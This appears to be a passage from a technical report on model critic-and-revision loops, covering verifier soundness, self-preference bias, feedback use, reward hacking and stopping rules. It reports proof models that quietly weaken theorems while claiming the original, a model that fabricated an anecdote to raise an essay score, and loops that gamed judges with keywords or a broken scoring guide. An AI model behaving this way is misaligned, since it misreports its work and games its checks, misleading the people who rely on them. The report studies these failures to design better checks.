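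Most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analyzed came from checking programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so its program rejected all nine correct solutions. The model's own tests missed the mistake because none included that lookup. A developer can catch many such failures by running the program on a solution known to be correct and on a few valid variations.

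A formal checker such as Lean can check a proof without using judgment. Each line of a Lean proof has one exact meaning, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the rules. This makes the generator's work harder, because it has to supply every detail in Lean's language. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries do not cover all of modern mathematics and that putting research into formal language can take months or years, even with AI assistance. Lean also rejects a proof with a small gap that a mathematician could easily fill.

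### What a sound verifier guarantees

Lean is a sound verifier for the statement it is given, but that statement may differ from the one the user intended. If a theorem is meant to cover all whole numbers but the Lean version covers only even ones, Lean will correctly accept a proof of the weaker result. If the formal version contains assumptions that contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

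Models sometimes change the theorem they were asked to prove. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes proof-writing models that altered a quantifier, added an assumption or proved a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. Because such a proof can be free of mathematical errors, the paper's system compares the original problem word for word with the claim that the proof establishes, and rejects the proof if they differ at all.

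Test programs have the same weakness, even when experts write them. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and discarded 45 because the original checkers were defective. In 35 of these, the checker ran as written but counted skipped tests as passes, so a solution could pass without doing the task.

### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A model that checks its own work can miss errors for two reasons. It may have a weakness, such as a missing fact or a tendency to misread a certain kind of image, that affects both the answer and the check. It may also rate text more highly when it resembles its own, which is called self-preference. In both cases the generator's and critic's errors are correlated, so faulty candidates pass more often than the critic's average error rate would suggest.

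In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often six small open models accept their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. When asked in a fresh context to judge their own answers, the models accepted an average of 71% of the wrong ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the critic had written it.

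When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their first attempt, they still repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. This suggests that they miss errors more because they cannot detect them than because the earlier text influences them. A narrower check worked better. The model compared its answer with a rival and identified one visible feature that would distinguish them, and a separate call then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the false acceptances but overturned 12% of the correct ones. The six models are small, and medical images seem to be especially hard, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general image questions.

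Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Verifier gain was smallest for self-checking and largest across families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Strong reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

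Self-preference in the narrower sense is harder to isolate. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges scored answers against specific criteria, and it was stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own. But a model also tends to judge poorly on the questions it gets wrong, which can look like favoritism even without self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with a case where self-preference was impossible. The bias is real but less widespread than earlier studies suggested. Only 51% of the examples from those studies remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90% of the total measured effect.

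Some models err in the opposite direction. In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite rejected 35% of its own correct answers, compared with 2% for the critic from another family. A designer therefore cannot assume which way a same-model critic will err and has to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones on the task at hand.

Repeating the check with the same model is of limited help, because each repetition is prone to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring how strongly the checks' errors correlate. If the correlation is high, changing the model family or the source of evidence is better than adding more checks.

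### Separate context and missing information

A common remedy is to give the critic a fresh context, as Rethlas does, but the measured benefit is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 items, which included code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to distinguish the two.

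A critic with a fresh context can also lack information it needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and wrote a matching conversation between the developer and the drafting model. Some defects were visible in the document, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve. Others were decisions the developer had made in the conversation but the document omitted. Claude Opus found 94.8% of these omissions when it had the conversation and 62.4% with the document alone. It found the visible defects about equally often with the conversation (87.5%) and without it (88.4%).

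Farrag's experiment shows that a critic needs to be given what the user asked for. A designer can give the critic the requirements and decisions while withholding the generator's arguments for its answer. The conversation in the experiment was scripted, so the experiment does not show whether a model's own reasoning would have misled it.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied what a model judge must see to catch errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give a cost. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range.

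This missing information mattered more than the choice of judge. On a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source text, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. Without the source, the most expensive judge did worse than the cheapest did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much. When given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. Adding a correct reference summary made judgments of news summaries worse, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways.

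A critic that doesn't know the task's requirements can make answers worse. On an instruction-following test, the model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. Revising them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered this to 70%. Asking for a revision without any criticism gave 87%, and providing an exact list of the failed constraints gave 90%. Most deployed critics see the user's request, but the score fell nearly as much when Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request and withheld only the constraints, as happens when the constraints are in a hidden system prompt.

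### Checking the critic's own report

A critic that has to look for faults often reports some that do not exist. A second check can test each reported fault before the loop acts on it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called OSVerify that does this. One component searches for possible errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts of it. Another judges separately whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar "meta-verifier" in training.

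The reasoning is that the generation-verification gap also applies to the critic. Finding an error means searching the whole proof, whereas confirming a reported one means examining a single claim. Nie and colleagues tested this for a setting in which human experts review every solution that passes. They capped false rejections at 5% and measured what share of invalid solutions the system filtered out. On competition problems, gpt-oss-120b filtered out 38% when it voted repeatedly on whole solutions and 70% with OSVerify. Training the component that confirms errors further raised this to 90%. On research-level problems, the corresponding figures were 36%, 58% and 62%.

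The cutoff for rejection was chosen using the test results, so a user who has to set it in advance may do somewhat worse. The method also can't help with an error that the first component never reports. Still, it has found mistakes outside benchmarks, including errors in published papers that their authors later confirmed.

Barkallah and colleagues make the first search easier by rewriting a proof before checking it. A model splits the proof into short modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. Separate calls then check each module on its own, and another call decides which of the reported problems matter. On olympiad-level proofs, this method and a direct reading of the whole proof both found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more errors than direct reading in a set of 100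 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected. Rewriting can alter the proof, so the system can compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.

### Seventeen accepted proofs

QED, a system from An and colleagues, combines several of these remedies to write and check proofs for open mathematical problems. The critic runs in a separate context and sees only the problem and the finished proof. It checks that the problem statement is unchanged, that each cited source contains the exact theorem, and that the parts of the argument fit together. The citation check targets the kind of flaw, described in the first section, that Rethlas let through. Only proofs that pass these checks go on to a line-by-line review.

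Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects for testing QED. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was both generator and critic, QED produced 214 candidate proofs, and the critic accepted 17. Experts confirmed all 17. With earlier versions of QED, An and colleagues had found that a model checking its own proofs in a separate call let through more faulty ones, though they give no figures. The later result suggests that a same-model critic can work well if the procedure is demanding enough.

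A sample of 17 accepted proofs, all correct, can rule out a poor critic but cannot establish near-perfect reliability. If only 53% of accepted proofs were correct, as in the example at the start of this section, the chance of 17 correct ones in a row would be about 1 in 50,000. If 90% were correct, the chance would be about 17%, and if 84% were correct, it would still be about 5%. These calculations treat the proofs as independent, but QED fully solved only five of the 18 projects, so some of the 17 proofs probably concern the same project and provide weaker evidence than 17 independent proofs would.

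An and colleagues describe the result as a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17. In this report's terms, it is a precision of 17 out of 17, because the false acceptance rate is the share of faulty candidates that the critic accepts. If all 197 rejected proofs were faulty, the critic accepted none of the 197 faulty proofs it saw, and a false acceptance rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely. But the paper reports no expert review of the rejected proofs, so the false rejection rate is unknown. If 17 of the 197 were correct, the critic rejected half of the correct proofs it saw.

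## How generators respond to criticism

When a critic reports a real fault, the generator may repair it or leave it in place, either by returning the same text or by changing something else. It may also change the candidate so that it passes the critic's check without being any better. The case for the loop assumes that the generator usually repairs the fault (premise 3). Testing this requires feedback that is known to be right, because otherwise a revision could fail because the feedback was wrong.

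### Nineteen models with exact feedback

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program as the critic. They gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that the program could check exactly, in three families of 480 cases each. Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and a few words or phrases that the text must contain. Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to be at given positions or to end given sentences. Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

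After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For a text of the wrong length, it gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times, with its earlier drafts and the program's reports in its context. A run succeeded when a single draft met every requirement. The program used the same rules for the feedback and the final verdict, so incorrect feedback cannot explain any of the failures.

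Average success across the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of cases solved by eight of the models.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, 1 revision | Length, 8 revisions | Lexical, 8 revisions | Compositional, 8 revisions | Mean after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
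| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

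Hardly any first draft had the right length, so nearly all the success on those tasks came from revision. Qwen3 1.7B, at the bottom of the table, gained 1.5 points or less in every task family from eight rounds of exact feedback. Model size was a poor guide to the results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better on average than both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

### Identical drafts and requested edits

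The difference between models in this test lies mostly in how they revise, rather than in how hard their own first drafts are to fix. The researchers took 240 exact-length cases and had pairs of models revise the same draft. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 17.1%. Starting from Qwen's drafts, the figures were 84.6% and 15.8%. Llama also beat Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, and its lead across all six comparisons ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

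In a further experiment on single edits, researchers asked ten models to add or remove between 1 and 50 words, varying only the request while keeping the draft fixed, and recorded how many words each model actually added or removed. Plotting the median edit against the request gives a response curve. A perfect reviser's edits would always equal the request. Each model had its own curve, which changed little across sets of texts.

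Models failed in several ways when asked to change the length of a text. When asked to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when told to delete and add too little when told to add. Instruction tuning improved the direction of edits much more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen3 8B. The tuned Llama moved in the right direction in 90.1% of edits, compared with 30.7% for its base model, while the tuned Qwen did so in 47.4%, compared with 39.1% for its base model. The tuned Qwen also made far fewer edits that increased the error, but it left the length unchanged more often.

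A model whose edits are usually close to the requested size can still fail most exact-length tasks, because a text that is one word off fails. Gemma 2 9B's median edits stayed fairly close to the request in both directions, yet it solved only 29.6% of these tasks.

### Repeated drafts and the dialogue history

Many failed runs got stuck repeating the same draft. At some point, the model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs, and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71% of the failed compositional ones, ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though each draft came back with a list of what was still wrong.

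Repetition predicts later failure. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about one-twentieth as high for runs made up entirely of repeats as for runs with none, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other features of the run. Repetition may not cause the failure, since a case too hard for the model could produce both. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

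The locally run models always chose the most likely next token, which could make repeats more common than random sampling would. A smaller check on 60 cases suggests that this setting had little effect on final success. Llama 3.1 8B had an average success rate of 83.9% with random sampling and a rate of 83.3% without it. For Qwen3 14B, the rates were 13.3% and 18.3%.

The dialogue history may also cause repetition, because earlier drafts in the context can make similar drafts more likely. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report. Removing the history raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose far less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to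 8.3% for GLM. The evidence for Llama's gain is borderline, since it is only nine more successes in 83 runs.

On lexical and compositional tasks with three other models, removing the history sometimes made the next draft less likely to be new. Depending on the model and task, the chance of a new draft rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 61. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points, excluding one combination with only 11 cases. Some of the falls can be explained by models returning their first draft unchanged, because clearing the history then recreated the prompt that had just produced the repeat.

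### What a nearly saturated test still shows

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 solved around 99% of the cases in every family, which shows that some language models can act on exact criticism. The test can no longer rank the best models, but it is still useful for choosing a cheaper generator, which developers may want when a loop calls the generator many times. A developer who chose one by size or reputation could end up with a model that ignores most of what the critic reports.

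The test also measures how many revisions a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, had solved 32.4% of the exact-length tasks after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. Even with a perfect critic, a loop that allowed this model only one revision would return a faulty text about two-thirds of the time. A generator with access to a word-counting program could avoid much of this delay by checking the length before submitting a draft.

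These tasks are narrow because the report specifies the exact change needed and success means meeting a formal rule. Criticism of a proof or a scientific argument usually leaves the generator with more to work out.

### Feedback from a critic that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case. The generators answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and did long multiplications. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution, then wrote advice on what had gone wrong. A filter removed any mention of the final answer from the advice. The generator could retry up to ten times, with all the earlier advice in its context.

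Accuracy usually rose over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short of their targets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ended 3 to 8 percentage points short.

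Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after the last round, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Between 62.8% and 100% of these errors, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended thinking, were cases in which Claude failed to use sound advice. This category includes both ignoring the advice and trying to follow it without the necessary skill. The clearest evidence of ignored feedback comes from multiple-choice questions, where models could have gone through the options but often kept returning to one or two that the critic had already marked wrong.

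Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for reasons why models fail to correct their answers and ruled out most of those they tested. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would correct that answer, and neither did the fame of the people and things in the question. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Raising the temperature in each round brought little improvement. Drawing 25 new answers, discarding those already marked wrong and picking one of the rest at random worked better. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the target.

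The models in this study date from late 2024 and early 2025. The gaps may well be smaller now, given how the best 2026 models handle exact feedback, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### What a useful message contains

The wording and contents of the critic's report can matter as much as the choice of generator. Ray and Goyal's text games, described in the first section, show which part of a message helps the generator. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The raw error message reported only that the command was not allowed. The longer messages added the location of the fault and the rejected command, and some also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point. The table gives the number of games won out of 50, with at most four calls per game.

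| Message after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the gain came from the list of allowed commands. Pointing out the fault without saying what would be acceptable added four wins for one model and one for the other, and putting the message into a structured format made almost no difference. The list also made extra rounds more useful. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight led to one more win for Qwen and two more for Llama with the list, but none for either with the raw message.

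This fits the experiments by Stechly and colleagues in the previous section, where naming the first error helped little on three of four tasks. But a list of valid moves also solves part of the problem for the generator. In a game that takes two correct steps to win, a list of 12 options leaves little to search. Nobody can write such a list for a proof or a large program, and Ray and Goyal advise that in those cases a critic report only what it can establish.

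A critic's explanation can still help when a problem has no list of options to choose from. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Maverick solved 8 more of the 30 AIME problems (26.7 percentage points) when the critic gave written advice than when it only marked answers wrong. That critic knew the solution, so a critic without it would probably help less.

Better feedback also leads to better essay revisions. In *FeedEval* (2026), a small model revised essays using feedback that an automatic filter had rated either high or low quality. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the version based on the high-quality feedback 70.3% of the time. The content of the criticism therefore affects the final text, but the comparison doesn't measure how much either revision improved on the original.

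*RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields with a checklist for each problem, separates finding a fault from fixing it. Most models improved substantially when the system gave them feedback but gained little over five rounds when they had to find the faults themselves, so they lacked a good critic. Reasoning models tended to keep correcting points they had already dealt with.

A generator that accepts all feedback passes the critic's errors into the work. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from faulty test cases, and even the latest models it tested often changed their code to satisfy the bad tests. However, a generator also wastes rounds if it resists correct feedback.

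### Essays that please the judge

A system is reward hacking when it raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The term comes from training, where it describes changes to a model's parameters. In a loop, the same thing can happen within one conversation, without any change to the parameters.

The main experiment on writing comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) and used models that are now obsolete. It started with 23 personal essays for college applications. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, and a second set of runs used GPT-4 in both roles. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on qualities such as grammar, depth and detail, gave it an overall score and wrote advice. The author then revised the essay, five times in all. For comparison, three human raters scored every version using the same criteria,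 and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. For the other qualities, the human scores leveled off after one revision or fell toward the end. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but human ratings of its later essays did improve.

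One of the GPT-3.5 runs shows how this can happen. The original essay is about a student who leads a choral speaking team and learns to inspire the members instead of ordering them to practice. Each total below is the sum of the judge's five marks for individual qualities.

| Version | Main change | Judge's total (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 29 |
| Revision 1 | Smoother wording throughout | 38 |
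| Revision 2 | More dramatic wording and two closing sentences about leadership | 43 |
| Revision 3 | None | 40 |
| Revision 4 | More closing sentences about leadership | 43 |
| Revision 5 | One more closing sentence about leadership | 40 |

The two sentences added in revision 2 make general claims about trust and collaboration, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. Revision 3 repeats revision 2 word for word, but the judge scored it three points lower and asked for specific ways the student had built trust. Revision 4 doesn't include any. It adds claims about an "empathetic and inclusive approach" and drops the original's joke about finishing in the top three, but the mark for detail still rose from 7 to 8.

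In an example from GPT-4, the judge's critique was that an essay about happiness needed personal anecdotes. The model added a made-up account of a lonely semester at college, and the essay's depth score rose from 7 to 9. The revision followed the advice exactly, but an applicant could not honestly submit it. This example comes from the setting in which the judge's scores and the average human ratings were furthest apart. The published human ratings are averages over many essays, so they don't show what readers thought of this one.

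Pan and colleagues suggest that when the same model writes and judges, it misreads the criteria in the same way in both roles, so each revision can drift toward text that it overrates. They also cite a separate 2024 study of feedback loops by Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, as judged by simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic. The engagement scores in that study may have been accurate, but the loop did not score toxicity.

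*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a critic whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks candidates correctly. Scoring errors do harm when they favor particular candidates. If a critic prefers long closing reflections, for example, revision produces more of them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote the prompts of systems for reviewing contracts and code. In one case, a model judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge favored certain keywords, and the loop began adding a fixed opening full of them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This is a field report by one engineer with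 small test sets, so it shows that such failures occur with 2026 models but not how often.

A rising score can also mean that the revisions fixed real problems. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models revised research papers in response to reviews by other models, and the scores went up. A human check of 22 papers compared the problems raised in the reviews with the revised text, and its results were consistent with the higher scores. But some papers, mostly about the limitations or risks of a method, still scored low after six rounds of revision. Human reviewers had accepted several of these papers at a leading conference, and the low scores seem to reflect the reviewing models' bias against the subject.

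Sometimes the score rises through luck alone. Suppose a revision makes a system 5 points worse, and a small test measures the change with a standard error of 5 points. The revision will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the test overstates the change by an average of 7.6 points, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points and keeps a revision that made the system 5 points worse. Choosing the best of several revisions makes such lucky results more likely, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

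Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and the loop kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of test questions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The critic judged every individual answer correctly, but its sample was too small for the number of decisions the loop based on it.

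### Remedies

The most direct way to detect these problems is to hide some criteria or test cases from the loop. Wahi's largest test set had 81 cases visible to the loop and 19 hidden. Pass rates rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones, which suggests real improvement. Most of his other sets had only four to eight hidden cases, too few to show anything except a collapse. According to Hu and Tang, testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

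The generator can't use hidden checks to find out what to repair, and *RefineBench* and the text games show that revision depends on detailed feedback. It is therefore sensible to give the generator full reports on the visible requirements and use the hidden ones only to measure progress. If the loop starts choosing candidates by their hidden scores, the winner's curse will affect those scores too.

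In the essay experiment, a new call to GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. However, this critic did not guide the revisions. If it had, its scores might have become inflated too. More relevant for design, the gap between the judge in the loop and the human raters was not statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. When they saw the same amount, there was a gap even if each saw only one earlier round. Pan and colleagues did not test a judge from another model family.

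Wahi starts each grader afresh in every iteration, but the generator, which writes the changes, keeps the grader's earlier objections while it retries. He warns that the generator can therefore still learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task better.

Persuasive wording has less effect on checks by ordinary programs than on model critics. In Wahi's system, a model's approval can't override a rejection by a program. Over about 50 iterations, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of which had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. But ordinary code can also let a bad change through. In an early version, the loop replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge's replies became unreadable. The surrounding code then filled in a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. On average, a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original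 judge's erratic 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken version.

Even a sound verifier checks only what someone thought to specify. In the exact-length tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus produced text with the right length and the required phrases in 42.9% of cases, but in only 31.3% did it also keep all the names and other entities that the researchers checked for afterward. So roughly a quarter of the texts that met the formal requirements had lost at least one of those entities. The drop was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, from about 88% to 85.2%.

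Fewer rounds give the generator less opportunity to exploit the critic, and when a model judges the work, most of the benefit tends to come early. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the graders' average score rose from 59% to 76% over two revisions, with about 13 points from the first and about 5 from the second. Scores fell for 18 of 147 projects after the first revision and for 35 after the second. These are the graders' own scores, so the real gain may be smaller. Together with the essay ratings, these results favor one or two revisions when a model is the critic. The exact-length tasks are different because several models were still making large gains after the fourth revision, and the score could rise only if the text met more of the stated requirements.

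## When to accept, revise, restart or give up

Revision fixes some faulty answers but damages some correct ones. If the decision module doesn't account for this damage, the final answers can be worse than the generator's first drafts. The argument for the loop therefore depends on a decision rule that keeps good answers and stops revising in time (premise 4).

### What happens when a loop always revises

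The simplest rule is to revise every answer in every round, whatever the critic reports. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the result with two probabilities. CL is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after a revision, and CS is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The correct answers after round t are the correct ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the revision fixed, so accuracy follows the recurrence

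Acc_t = CL · Acc_(t−1) + CS · (1 − Acc_(t−1)).

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it fixes. If U is the accuracy at that point, then U(1 − CL) = (1 − U)CS, and therefore

U = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting U from both sides of the recurrence gives Acc_t − U = (CL − CS)(Acc_(t−1) − U), so each round multiplies the remaining distance to U by CL − CS.

Suppose CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.3. Accuracy then approaches a limit of 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then to 69.6%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 78% and keeps falling toward 75%. Revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones, but at 80% accuracy there are four times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so it spoils more answers than it fixes.

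The formula assumes that CL and CS stay constant across rounds. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds for a single question, because the model sees only its latest answer. It may not hold across a set of questions, because the easy repairs tend to come first. Suppose every answer starts out wrong, and each revision fixes 60% of the wrong answers to half the questions and none of the others. CS is 30% in the first round and 17% in the second.

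Yang and colleagues tested the assumption directly on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and found that CL and CS were nearly constant over several rounds. They also estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict the next rounds. The predictions closely matched five real rounds for the combinations they tried out of eight models and eight datasets. When they set Llama's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, it ended at the same level each time. In these tests, the system asked the model the question again, with no outside critic.

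The recurrence fits data from another experiment less well. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-3B judge and revise its own answers to school math problems. The first revision fixed 42.3% of the wrong answers and made 2.0% of the correct ones wrong. From a starting accuracy of 74.0%, the recurrence predicts about 94% after five rounds, but measured accuracy was 87.5%. The recurrence would tend to overestimate accuracy if the easy repairs came first.

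It also explains why a badly worded request can make answers worse. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama gave up more of its correct answers. The limit that its accuracy approached fell below its starting accuracy, so each round made it less accurate.

### Keeping the old answer unless the new one is better

A decision module that could always tell which of two answers was correct would never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. CL would then be 1, and each round would multiply the share of wrong answers by 1 − CS. In the example, accuracy would rise from 60% to 72% and then 80.4%, approaching 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated this by freezing each answer as soon as it was correct, and the measured accuracy again followed the formula. If the generator can never solve some of the questions, coverage caps accuracy below 100%.

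Real comparisons go wrong in both directions. Let g be the chance that the rule adopts a revision that fixes the answer, and e the chance that it adopts one that spoils it. The limit becomes

g · CS / (g · CS + e · (1 − CL)).

With g = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the limit rises from 75% to 92%. If the rule chose between the two answers at random, g and e would be equal and the limit would stay at 75%, though accuracy would take longer to reach it. Keeping old answers therefore helps only if the critic compares answers better than chance.

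Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Guard, a very cautious rule for accepting revisions. The critic votes eight times on each answer, and a new answer replaces the old one only if it gets at least five more votes than the old one did. This rule blocks many good revisions as well as bad ones.

### Choosing between revision and a fresh start

The decision module can choose whether to revise each answer based on how likely that answer is to be correct. If an answer is correct with probability b, its revision is correct with probability b · CL + (1 − b) · CS. This is higher than b only when b is below U, the limit of the recurrence. With CL = 0.9 and CS = 0.3, U is 0.75, so the module should revise answers that are less than 75% likely to be correct and leave the others unchanged.

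The estimate of b comes from the critic's report. Suppose 60% of first drafts are correct, and the critic passes 90% of the correct drafts and 20% of the faulty ones. A draft that passes then has an 87% chance of being correct, and revising it would lower that to 82%. A draft that fails has a 16% chance, and revising it would raise that to 39%.

Even then, revision may not be the best choice. A completely new draft is correct 60% of the time on an average question. Questions whose first draft failed are probably harder than average, so a restart will succeed less often on them, but the loop should still restart if the success rate is above 39%. Revision is better when most of a draft is sound and the critic can identify the errors. If the whole approach is mistaken, the old text may only mislead the generator.

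### Requiring several passes

A loop can reduce false acceptances by repeating the check and accepting a candidate only if it passes every time. For example, Huang and Yang's 2025 pipeline for olympiad problems requires a candidate to pass five times.

Suppose a loop accepts a candidate only if it passes five checks. 10% of candidates are correct, and on each check the critic passes 95% of correct candidates and 30% of faulty ones. If the checks are independent, a correct candidate passes all five with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, and a faulty one with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. About 97% of accepted answers are then correct.

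Now suppose that 5% of the faulty candidates contain an error the critic never detects, so they pass every check. The other faulty candidates still pass each check 30% of the time. The table compares the two cases.

| Passes required | Accepted answers correct, independent checks | Accepted answers correct, 5% of faults invisible | Correct candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 5% |
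| 3 | 78% | 56% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 62% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 57% | 40% |

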